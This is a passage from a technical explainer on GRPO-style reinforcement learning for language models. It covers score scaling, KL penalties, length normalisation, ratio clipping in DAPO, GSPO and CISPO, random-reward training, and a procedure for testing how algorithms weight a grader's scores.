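where $\xi$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a mean-only run multiplies every score by $\phi$. The gradient becomes $\phi$ times as large, so $m$ grows by $\phi$ and $v$ by $\phi^2$. The square root of $v$ then grows by $\phi$, and the factor cancels.

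*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for runs without a KL penalty, provided that $\epsilon$ is negligible next to $\phi\sqrt v$. The paper does not test the result by training models at different score scales. The result implies that a mean-only run with marks out of 10 should behave almost exactly like one with marks out of 1, although its gradients are ten times as large.

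The cancellation applies only when all the scores in a batch are multiplied by the same factor. Scaling the scores for just one prompt changes the direction of the gradient, and no optimiser setting undoes that. Similarly, in comparisons between GRPO and mean-only GRPO, AdamW largely removes the overall difference in the size of the advantages but leaves the difference in how much each prompt counts.

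The factor also has to stay the same throughout the run. If a developer switches from marks out of 1 to marks out of 10 halfway through, $m$ adjusts within a few dozen steps, but $v$ needs thousands with PyTorch's default settings. If the gradient is otherwise constant, the updates grow to about five times their normal size within 20 steps of the switch. With a decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999, $v$ adjusts much faster and the updates grow by only about 10%.

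### Where the scale still counts

A KL penalty breaks the cancellation. Write $g_A$ for the gradient from the scores and $g_R$ for the gradient of the penalty before its coefficient $\beta$. After scaling, the total is

$$\phi\, g_A - \beta\, g_R = \phi\Big(g_A - \frac{\beta}{\phi}\, g_R\Big)$$

AdamW absorbs the $\phi$ outside the bracket but not the one inside, so in a run that only subtracts the mean, multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by 10. Fontana and colleagues state this as a general property of GRPO-style methods, but their derivation holds the weights on the advantages fixed. In standard GRPO, those weights include division by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels the scale before the KL penalty is applied.

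Gradient-norm clipping is a second exception. Training code often shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, such as 1, before passing it to the optimiser. Suppose that two batches give gradients of length 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the lengths 2 and 0.5, and clipping shortens the first to 1. The first batch then counts twice as much as the second, instead of four times as much. If a run hits the limit at nearly every step, a batch full of informative groups gets no more weight than a batch with hardly any.

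The constant $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, and Fontana and colleagues note that papers often omit the value. In a model with a billion parameters, a gradient of length 0.3 has typical entries of about $10^{-5}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a parameter whose gradient entry is that size moves 50% as far as it would without the constant, and multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 91%. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, it moves at least 99.9% as far, with or without the multiplication.

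The $\delta$ that GRPO adds to the standard deviation of the group's scores is usually too small to matter, but some developers may choose a larger one to keep near-ties from producing large advantages. In a group with scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, setting $\delta = 0.1$ reduces the best answer's advantage from 1.73 to 0.14. If the judge then switches to marking out of 10, so that the scores become 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.2, that advantage rises to 0.80 because the same $\delta$ is smaller relative to the standard deviation.

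None of this is visible in the loss curve. At the first update on a batch, the advantages in each group sum to zero. If the formula also averages over each answer's length, the part of the loss that comes from the scores is exactly zero, whatever their scale. Fontana and colleagues advise against using the loss to monitor progress. The average score, the length of the gradient before clipping and the distance from the reference model are more useful to log.

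### Where training settles under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training settles where the push from the scores and the pull towards the reference model cancel. The optimiser affects how the model gets there but not where the balance lies. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculated the settled model on the assumption that training can set the probability of each answer freely. They also left out ratio clipping. In very large groups, every answer $y$ that the settled model still gives satisfies

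$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-\dfrac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta\,\sigma}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the scores under the settled model. Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies both $r(y)-\bar r$ and $\sigma$ by 10, so the settled model stays the same. Without spread division, the $\sigma$ drops out of the formula, and only the ratio of the score scale to $\beta$ matters.

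For pass-or-fail scores, let $s$ be the score for a pass, $p_0$ the reference model's pass rate and $p$ the settled pass rate. The formula then becomes

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \beta\,(p-p_0)=\sqrt{p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \text{mean-only:}\quad \beta\,(p-p_0)=s\,p(1-p)$$

The table gives the settled pass rate for a prompt that the reference model passes 1/8 of the time.

| Score for a pass | KL coefficient | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO |
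|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 67.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67.4% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 96.5% | 89.4% |

A developer who copies a KL coefficient from a mean-only run also has to copy the score scale. Under GRPO, the developer can copy the coefficient alone, although group size has some influence. With two rollouts per group and a coefficient of 0.04, GRPO settles at 96.5%.

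Vojnovic and Yun describe $\beta\sigma$ as the effective strength of the penalty. It shrinks as the model's answers become more alike in score, so the penalty is weakest when the scores give the least information about which answers are better. Suppose a judge always gives 0.82 to answers with a bulleted list and 0.80 to the rest, and the reference model uses a list half the time. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, mean-only GRPO settles at 62% lists because the penalty outweighs such a small gain, while GRPO settles at 99.96%.

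A training run may never reach these settled pass rates. For a prompt that the reference model passes once in a million attempts, the GRPO formula still gives a settled pass rate above 99.8%, but a real run would almost never sample the first success. The calculation also leaves out how updates for other prompts change the answers to this one.

The numbers depend on the form of the penalty as well. The value of GRPO's penalty estimates the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient belongs to the divergence in the opposite direction. If the code corrects this and leaves out spread division, the settled model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the standard result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*,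 take logarithms and subtract the group's average, which gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} - \text{group average} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\beta}$$

With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, a score lead of 0.2 multiplies one answer's probability relative to another's by $e^5$, or about 148. Multiplying the scores and $\beta$ by the same number leaves this factor unchanged.

Combining the corrected penalty with spread division is riskier. In large groups, the push from the scores grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 1, and it grows faster than the penalty. On the prompt with a reference pass rate of 1/8, the pass rate still goes to 1 unless $\beta$ is above about 0.75.

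### Group, batch and running spread

Dividing by the spread of scores across the whole batch keeps a near-tied group's advantages small as long as scores differ substantially within other groups. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, use a batch-wide spread because their method samples more rollouts for harder prompts. They say it stops large groups from dominating the gradient. It does keep a lone success from getting a far larger advantage in a large group than in a small one, but dividing every group by the same number cannot change the groups' relative weights. The *C-GRPO* loss averages over all rollouts, so a group of 16 still contributes twice as many terms as a group of eight.

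The batch's spread also depends on how many groups are tied. Suppose a batch has 32 groups of eight, 31 of them are tied, and the remaining group has four passes. Each pass gets an advantage of 5.7, whereas dividing by the group's own spread would give 1. Excluding tied groups from the calculation removes this effect, but batch-level division still magnifies noise when every group in the batch is nearly tied, just as GRPO does.

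A running estimate changes more slowly. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, trained a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with a probability for each option. An answer's score was the logarithm of its target probability divided by the model's probability. Once the model matches the target on a question, only tiny differences remain between the scores, and GRPO would enlarge them to full size. The researchers instead divided by one number shared across questions, which they updated after each question:

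$$\hat\sigma \leftarrow 0.99\,\hat\sigma + 0.01\,\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})$$

Each step uses 16 questions, so half of the estimate comes from roughly the last four steps. One batch of nearly tied scores hardly changes the estimate. But if the grader's scores suddenly become ten times as large, the advantages are far too large for several steps, and the estimate takes about 14 steps to come within 10% of its new value.

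In their test on a model with 0.85 billion parameters, the choice between the running estimate and each question's own spread made no measurable difference. Accuracy was 67.1% with both. The average error in the probabilities they wanted to correct was 5.8 points with the running estimate and 6.1 with the question's own spread, a difference within the variation between seeds. This is a favourable case for a shared divisor, since the questions differ in how much is left to learn. The comparison by Ge and colleagues slightly favoured the group's spread over the batch's.

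Accuracy results give little reason to prefer any of the three. A stronger reason to use a batch or running estimate is that it preserves the weights a developer sets on individual prompts and usually keeps small score differences small. A running estimate is safer than a batch estimate when batches are small or when scores are tied within most groups.

### Ceilings on scores and on advantages

Scaling and shifting scores preserve the proportions between their differences. Caps and curves change those proportions, and later division does not restore them. Suppose a judge gives six poor summaries 0.2 each, a good one 0.7 and an excellent one 1.0. The table shows the GRPO advantages after different treatments of these scores.

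| Treatment | Each poor answer | Good answer | Excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.56 | +1.16 | +2.19 |
| Scores capped at 0.7 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantages capped at ±1.5 | −0.56 | +1.16 | +1.50 |
| Scores squared | −0.53 | +0.83 | +2.37 |
| Square root of scores | −0.57 | +1.31 | +2.09 |
| Advantages multiplied by score | −0.11 | +0.81 | +2.19 |

Capping the scores at 0.7 gives the good and the excellent summary the same score, so training no longer favors the excellent one, and the good one gets a larger advantage than it would without the cap. This is appropriate if anything above 0.7 is good enough, or if the judge can't rank answers reliably above that level. A cap also limits the damage from a mistaken extreme score. The drawback appears later in the run, when all the answers in some groups reach the cap and tie, so that any length penalty determines their advantages.

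A cap on advantages keeps the order of the answers and limits the weight of any one answer in the update. Ratio clipping is a separate mechanism that stops a token's gradient only after the token's probability has moved. When scores are pass-or-fail and advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a cap of 1.5 affects successes if fewer than 31% of the group pass, or one or two answers out of eight. The advantage of a lone success in eight drops from 2.65 to 1.5, while the seven failures stay at −0.38 each. On a prompt with a pass rate of 1/8, this reduces the expected update from a group with one pass by 38%. In a group of 64, a lone success drops from 7.94 to 1.5.

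A cap reduces how much the model learns from a lone pass (the only passing response in a group), even when the pass is genuine, so whether the cap helps depends on how often such passes are genuine. Checking a sample of them is a better way to choose the cap than using a default value.

In mean-only GRPO, the effect of the cap depends on the score scale. With scores from 0 to 1, no advantage can exceed 1, so a cap of 1.5 has no effect. If the same scores are multiplied by 10, the cap reduces the advantage of the lone success on prompt C from 8.75 to 1.5 and leaves the advantage of each failure at −1.25.

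### Curved rescaling

Raising scores to a power changes the gaps between them without creating ties. Squaring widens the gaps at the top of the range, so the excellent summary gains and the good one loses. A square root does the opposite, narrowing the gaps at the top much as a soft ceiling does.

The curve also changes how training treats risk. The safe strategy always scores 0.6, while the risky one scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Squaring the scores lowers the safe strategy's average from 0.6 to 0.36 but leaves the risky one's at 0.5, so mean-only GRPO favours the risky strategy. Capping the original scores at 0.6 leaves the safe strategy's average unchanged and lowers the risky one's to 0.3, so training favours the safe strategy more than it did with the original scores.

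A shift changes the advantages if it is applied before the curve. Adding 5 to the eight summaries' scores and then squaring them gives advantages of −0.56, +1.13 and +2.21, almost the same as without squaring. The square is nearly a straight line between 5.2 and 6, and GRPO removes straight-line changes. Any power or other curve therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero.

Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, used a curve to train vision-language models to estimate distances and sizes from images. The score for an answer with squared error $e$ is

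$$\frac{2}{1+\exp(k\,e)}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect estimate and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The sharpness $k$ rises from 1 to 100 during training. If distances are in metres, the score for an estimate that is off by 0.1 m drops from 0.995 at the start to 0.54 at the end, and the score for one that is off by 0.5 m drops from 0.88 to practically 0. While $ke$ is small, the curve is close to the straight line $1 - ke/2$, and GRPO's division cancels $k$. The schedule therefore changes the advantages only when some answers have errors large enough to reach the curved part.

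They also multiplied each advantage by the answer's score, as in the last row of the table. Their formula allows the score to be raised to a power, but the experiments used a power of 1. The multiplication can only shrink advantages, and it shrinks those of low-scoring answers most, although the paper presents it as a way to recover learning signal from those answers. Advantages in a tied group stay at zero. The multiplication also does little to reduce the advantages produced by most near-ties at the top of the range, since an answer that leads its group by 0.82 to 0.80 keeps 82% of its advantage.

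The table gives accuracy on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos.

| Scores | Advantages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Standard GRPO | 54.4% |
| Curve with fixed sharpness | Standard GRPO | 53.8% |
| Curve with fixed sharpness | Multiplied by score | 55.4% |
| Curve with rising sharpness | Multiplied by score | 60.0% |

The curve alone brought no gain, the multiplication added 1.6 points, and raising the sharpness during training added 4.6. Every run in this sequence that raised the sharpness also used the multiplication, so the schedule might have worked as well with standard advantages. For a numerical task where closer answers are worth more, tightening the tolerance as the model improves is the part worth trying first.

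## Spreading a score over tokens and limiting the update

Comparing and rescaling the scores gives each answer a single advantage, but the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens, and an answer can have thousands of them. The formula must also set how much of the advantage each token gets and how far a token's probability can move before that token stops contributing to the update.

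### One advantage for every token

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

REINFORCE therefore requires copying the full advantage to every token, but this is a crude way to assign credit. If a solution has nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. The correct steps also appear in answers that pass, so their probability recovers, but only over many rollouts.

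Standard GRPO then divides each token's contribution to the update by the length of the answer, which REINFORCE does not do. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.38, each token is weighted by −0.0038 in a 100-token answer and by −0.00038 in a 1,000-token answer.

| Divide by | Push on each token, short answer | Push on each token, long answer | Total push, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
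| The answer's own length (GRPO) | −0.0038 | −0.00038 | −0.38 and −0.38 |
| The average length, 550 (DAPO) | −0.00069 | −0.00069 | −0.069 and −0.69 |
| A constant such as 2,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.00019 | −0.00019 | −0.019 and −0.19 |

GRPO penalises each token of the long answer a tenth as much. In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues point out that training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, because each token is reinforced more when a correct answer is short and penalised less when a wrong answer is long.

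Dividing by length can make a wrong answer more probable. Suppose a model gives three answers to a prompt equally often: a wrong guess of 100 tokens, a correct solution of 400 and a wrong ramble of 1,000. The pass rate is 1/3, so the mean-only advantages are +0.67 for the solution and −0.33 for the other two. Divided by length, they become −0.0033 for the guess, +0.0017 for the solution and −0.0003 for the ramble, and their average is −0.0007. If training can set the three probabilities freely, answers with above-average values become more probable, so the ramble gains probability along with the solution, and the guess loses it.

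Dividing by length makes the subtracted baseline differ between answers, so it no longer cancels. The remaining term pushes the model away from short answers.

The effect on overall length is often smaller than this example suggests. Passing and failing rollouts have equal total weight in a group, so if right and wrong answers have similar lengths, the pressure towards shorter passing answers is offset by the pressure towards longer failing ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation and concludes that the bias does little harm in GRPO.

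### Two corrections and the evidence for them

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. The choice of constant changes only the size of the gradient. *DAPO* (2025) adds up the terms for all tokens in a prompt's group of answers and divides by the number of tokens in that group. Each token in a group with answers of about 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a group with answers of about 100. Code that divides by the token count of the whole batch removes this difference within a batch.

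With either correction, long answers have more total influence, as *HISPO* (2026) notes about DAPO. The gradient of the expected score requires this, but it means one very long answer can dominate a small batch.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO raised reward and answer length together. Dr. GRPO, which also omits division by the spread of scores, curbed the growth in length, as it did in the Qwen runs. Liu and colleagues warn that developers could mistake such growth for a new ability to reason at length. They also found division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of which predate GRPO. PPO's formula contains no such division, and they suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every text has the same fixed length.

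*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that wrong answers contribute to the lengthening. Supervised training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than supervised training on correct answers only.

The DAPO team added its changes one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

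| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise answers close to the length limit | 41% |
| + average over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Averaging over all tokens added one point, which is too little to count as evidence on a set of 30 problems, and the gain from each change also depends on the order in which the team added them. Long answers give a better reason to average this way. With GRPO's averaging, the team saw gibberish and repetition in very long answers because the penalty per token was too weak to suppress them, while length and entropy (the variety of the model's output) rose.

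Ignoring truncated answers brought a larger gain. When an answer runs into the length limit, the grader finds no final result and marks it wrong, and the update then lowers the probability of every token in it, even if the reasoning was sound. DAPO first removed such answers from the loss. It later added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A developer who sees answers growing should check the lengths of correct, wrong and truncated answers separately, because the remedies differ.

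### How ratio clipping works

The other part of the formula limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token. GRPO takes the smaller of $\rho \hat A$ and $\operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability relative to when the model sampled it. When the smaller value is the clipped one, it no longer depends on the model's parameters, so the token has no gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ there are four cases:

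| Advantage | Token's probability since sampling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up by more than 20% | The push up stops |
| Positive | Down by more than 20% | The push up continues |
| Negative | Down by more than 20% | The push down stops |
| Negative | Up by more than 20% | The push down continues |

Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability ratio $\rho$ has moved past the clipping limit in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. If the ratio has moved the other way, the gradient remains and can correct it. When the advantage is negative, that gradient grows with $\rho$ without an upper bound.

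The limit is a fraction of the starting probability, so the room it leaves depends on how likely the token was:

| Probability when sampled | Push up stops at | Push up stops at, upper limit 0.28 | Push down stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.768 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | Never | Never | 0.72 |

A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. The upper limit therefore restrains only tokens whose probability started below about 0.833.

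Clipping stops a token's score from pushing its probability further past the limit, but it doesn't keep the probability within the limit. A large step can carry the probability past it, updates on other text can move the probability further, and the clipping rule does nothing to bring it back.

On the first update after sampling, the model is still the one that wrote the rollouts, so every ratio is 1. Clipping therefore never acts in a run with a single update per batch, such as the original GRPO experiment. (This assumes that the same software computes both probabilities. The programs that generate text and those that train the model round numbers differently, so teams usually recompute the old probabilities with the training program.)

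DAPO sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, using each answer once. An answer's score therefore can't have changed its tokens' probabilities before its own update, so its ratios change only because of earlier updates on other answers. Clipping drops part of a score when those earlier updates have already pushed the same token far enough in the same direction, so which scores are affected depends partly on the order of the updates.

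Larger advantages change token probabilities more per update, so those tokens reach the clipping limit sooner. Suppose a run repeats small, plain gradient steps on a group of eight rollouts in which only one passes. That rollout's tokens reach the limit in about a third as many steps with its GRPO advantage of 2.65 as with its mean-only advantage of 0.875. AdamW cancels a factor that all advantages share, but the differences between rollouts remain. Clipping can therefore remove part of the extra weight that rare successes get from dividing by the standard deviation, especially when those successes depend on unlikely tokens.

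### A higher upper limit

DAPO raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 after entropy fell quickly and some groups consisted of nearly identical answers. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The paper concluded that the limit was making it hard for unlikely tokens to become more likely, and a model needs those tokens to try new approaches.

Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.28 has a small effect in a single batch, letting a token at probability 0.01 rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The difference compounds because each batch starts from the current probability. If updates never overshoot the limit, a token needs at least 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with a limit of 0.2, and at least 16 with 0.28.

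The team left the lower limit at 0.2, reasoning that more room below would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change, and accuracy rose from 36% to 38% in the cumulative table.

### Clipping and the variety of answers

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two limits have opposite effects. At most positions in a text, a language model gives one next token a high probability. That probability is already too high to rise by 20%, so the upper limit doesn't affect it. The upper limit only limits how much probability unlikely tokens can gain, which keeps the distribution peaked and lowers entropy. The lower limit limits how much probability unlikely tokens can lose, which preserves variety.

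The proof covers one small update in a simplified model with a separate parameter for each token in each context. It also requires a very strong favourite, with a probability of at least about 98.7% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its favourite token a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions but leaves out many where the model is undecided. The direction of the effect also depends on the favourites. In a network with random weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, entropy stayed roughly constant during training.

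Park and colleagues made one AdamW update on a 3-billion-parameter model, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and then changed only the clipping in the second update. In that single update, out of the hundreds in a training run, low-side clipping raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 and high-side clipping lowered it by about 0.0015.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of three settings, using correct scores. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs.

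| Clipping | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit made the model more likely to find at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but it didn't improve a typical attempt. It also made training less stable. On MATH500, the standard deviation across runs was about 11 points for both measures, compared with at most 2 with both limits in place, so at least one run probably went badly.

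Across 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy was strongly associated with at least one success in 32 attempts but had no clear relation to average accuracy. A developer therefore has more reason to raise the upper limit when sampling many answers and keeping the best than when using the first answer. Factors other than clipping also affect entropy. With correct scores, entropy fell even without an upper limit, because training also suppresses wrong lines of reasoning.

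### Training on random scores

Scoring answers by coin flip isolates the effect of clipping. Each answer is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage, so without clipping the updates cancel on average. Yet the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* reported large gains on MATH500 after training Qwen-Math models on such scores. Most other model families did not improve.

The paper attributed the effect to clipping. Suppose that chance updates have made an unlikely token 30% more probable. If the next coin flip gives the answer containing it a positive advantage, clipping blocks a further increase. If the flip gives a negative advantage, clipping allows the decrease, so on average the token's probability falls back. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, so its gains aren't reversed in this way. The lower limit works against this by raising tokens that have fallen,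 but Park and colleagues found that the upper limit has the larger effect when both are 0.2. Probability then drifts towards tokens that were already likely. If those tokens mostly lead to correct answers, accuracy could improve even though the coin flips carry no information about correctness.

Park and colleagues observed this drift in experiments with Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, where training on random scores with clipping lowered entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that entropy rose without clipping.

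It is less clear whether the drift causes the gains. Chen and colleagues trained that model repeatedly with random scores, groups of 16 and no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Stricter clipping limits of 0.1 and 0.15, with six runs each, gave similarly mixed results, and the successful runs ended near 70% whatever the limit. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained without clipping, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. The gains therefore cannot require clipping or falling entropy.

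Chen and colleagues also report that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This estimate is weaker evidence than the experiments because, under random scores, the unclipped part averages out to zero over many updates while the correction consistently pushes updates in the same direction, so even a small correction could matter.

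Their own explanation starts from the number of correct answers in a group, $n_c$. Random scores mislabel some of them, and the correct answers lose an average total advantage (before spread division) of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

compared with accurate scores. The loss shrinks as a model goes from solving half of its attempts to solving nearly all, which fits their finding that stronger models gained more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model did not show similar gains. When the training problems were harder, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy wandered up and down, while stronger models still improved at first. But the expression equals the whole advantage that accurate scores would have given the correct answers. Random scores leave them with an average of zero, for strong and weak models alike. The argument can explain why strong models suffer less from noise, but not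 why any model gets better.

The reported gains are still disputed. *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025) attributes them to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and in its experiments random scores did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Chen and colleagues reply that that paper used a different dataset, a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The prompts also differ. *Spurious Rewards* did not tell the model to put its final answer in a box, and Qwen-Math's accuracy depends heavily on such instructions, so some of its gain may come from formatting.

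Another possible explanation is that Qwen-Math had already seen the MATH500 problems. Chen and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation because the distilled Llama model also improved. But they describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH500 in one passage and treat Llama as uncontaminated in another. Nobody has yet shown why accuracy rises in the runs where it does.

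If training on random scores under the same settings raises a benchmark result by ten points, a developer cannot treat a ten-point gain with a real grader as evidence of that grader's quality.

### Limits on whole answers

Limits on single tokens do not limit the answer as a whole. If each token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more probable, GRPO clips nothing, although the answer has become about 21,000 times as probable. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the limit should apply to the unit that the grader scored. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

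$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answer, and $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips $s_i$ according to the sign of the advantage, as GRPO does with each token's ratio. The mean varies much less than the individual ratios, so GSPO uses far narrower limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. It stops pushing up a 1,000-token answer once the whole answer is about 1.5 times as probable as it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The threshold is 1.04 times for a 100-token answer and 55 times for a 10,000-token answer.

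GSPO applies an answer's score to all of its tokens or to none. In a 1,000-token answer, one token doubling in probability is enough to push the average change over the limit. A passing answer then has no effect on the update, even if the probabilities of its other 999 tokens have not changed. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises this waste and also the reverse case, in which large shifts in the middle of an answer average out and stay within the limit.

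Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but reached better accuracy with the same amount of computation. They take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. In such a model, one update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same text, which causes large changes in the token ratios. GRPO needed a workaround that reuses the experts chosen before the update, while GSPO trained stably without it. The evidence comes from GSPO's developers, who used the method for their Qwen3 models, and is limited to a type of model in which token-level ratios are especially unstable.

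GSPO uses the ratio to decide which answers to clip and to multiply the gradients of the rest. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a version without the multiplication. The learning curves of the two versions mostly overlapped, so clipping seems to matter much more than the multiplication. This is expected because the clipping limits are narrow. Most unclipped answers have a ratio very close to 1, so multiplying by it barely changes their gradients.

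Like GRPO, GSPO divides by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a weak penalty. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that this length bias affects training more in GSPO than in GRPO. A likely reason is that clipping whole answers upsets the balance between passing and failing rollouts that keeps the bias small in GRPO.

### Limiting the weight and keeping the gradient

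CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, keeps the gradient of every token and limits only its weight. For each token the update uses

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\;\hat A_i\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

and treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose that a token in a passing answer has become 50% more probable and the upper limit is 0.2. In GRPO the token's push is zero. In CISPO it is 1.2 times the advantage.

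| Method | When an answer's score stops reaching a token |
|---|---|
| GRPO | When that token has moved past the limit in the direction of the push |
| GSPO | When the whole answer has moved past the limit in the direction of the push |
| CISPO | Never |

The difference between GRPO and CISPO matters most for rare tokens in successful answers, which are the first to hit GRPO's upper limit. Such a token might be where the model starts to check an earlier step or switches to another method. CISPO keeps reinforcing it in every update on the batch.

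CISPO's limit also ignores the sign of the advantage. With random scores, positive and negative updates to a token have the same weight and cancel on average, so the drift towards outputs the model was already likely to produce should disappear. GSPO's clipping depends on the sign, so it can still produce this drift.

CISPO does not stop updating a token whose probability has already moved a long way. If a run makes many updates per batch, the developer has to limit this movement by other means, such as a lower learning rate, fewer updates or a KL penalty.

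## Testing what one grader teaches under different algorithms

The steps that compare, divide and filter scores run outside the model, so a developer can apply them to saved scores before training starts. One batch of rollouts is enough to show how differently two algorithms would use the same grader's scores.

### A test to run before training

1. Pick a few hundred training prompts that cover every type of task, and sample a group of answers to each from the current model. Use the group size, temperature and length limit planned for the run.
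2. Save each component of each score separately, along with the answer's length and whether it completed the task.
3. Compute the advantages under every candidate algorithm.
4. In each group, add up the positive advantages and divide by the number of rollouts. Call the result the group's push.
5. Divide each push by the total over all groups, and compare the shares by type of prompt.
6. Repeat the calculation for each component alone. Take its weight times its distance from its group mean, and divide by whatever the algorithm divides the total score by.
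7. Read the answers with the largest advantages under each algorithm.

For pass-or-fail scores, the push equals the number that multiplies the gradient difference, which is $\sigma$ under GRPO and $\sigma^2$ under mean-only GRPO. On prompt B, four passes in a group of eight, each with an advantage of +1, give a push of 0.5. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares algorithms by the sum of all absolute advantages in a group, which is the push times twice the group size. With a baseline other than the group's mean, the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero, and half the average absolute advantage is the better measure.

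The running batch has four prompts, A to D, with 7, 4, 1 and 0 passes out of eight. Each program now also earns a brevity bonus of 0.1 minus 0.01 for every 100 tokens. Suppose the eight programs on each prompt are 100, 200 and so on up to 800 tokens long, so the bonus runs from 0.09 down to 0.02. The failure on A is 400 tokens long, the success on C is 500, and passes and failures on B have the same average length. The table gives each prompt's share of the total push.

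| Prompt | GRPO | Mean-only | GRPO with bonus | Mean-only with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 7 passes | 28% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| B, 4 passes | 43% | 53% | 31% | 52% |
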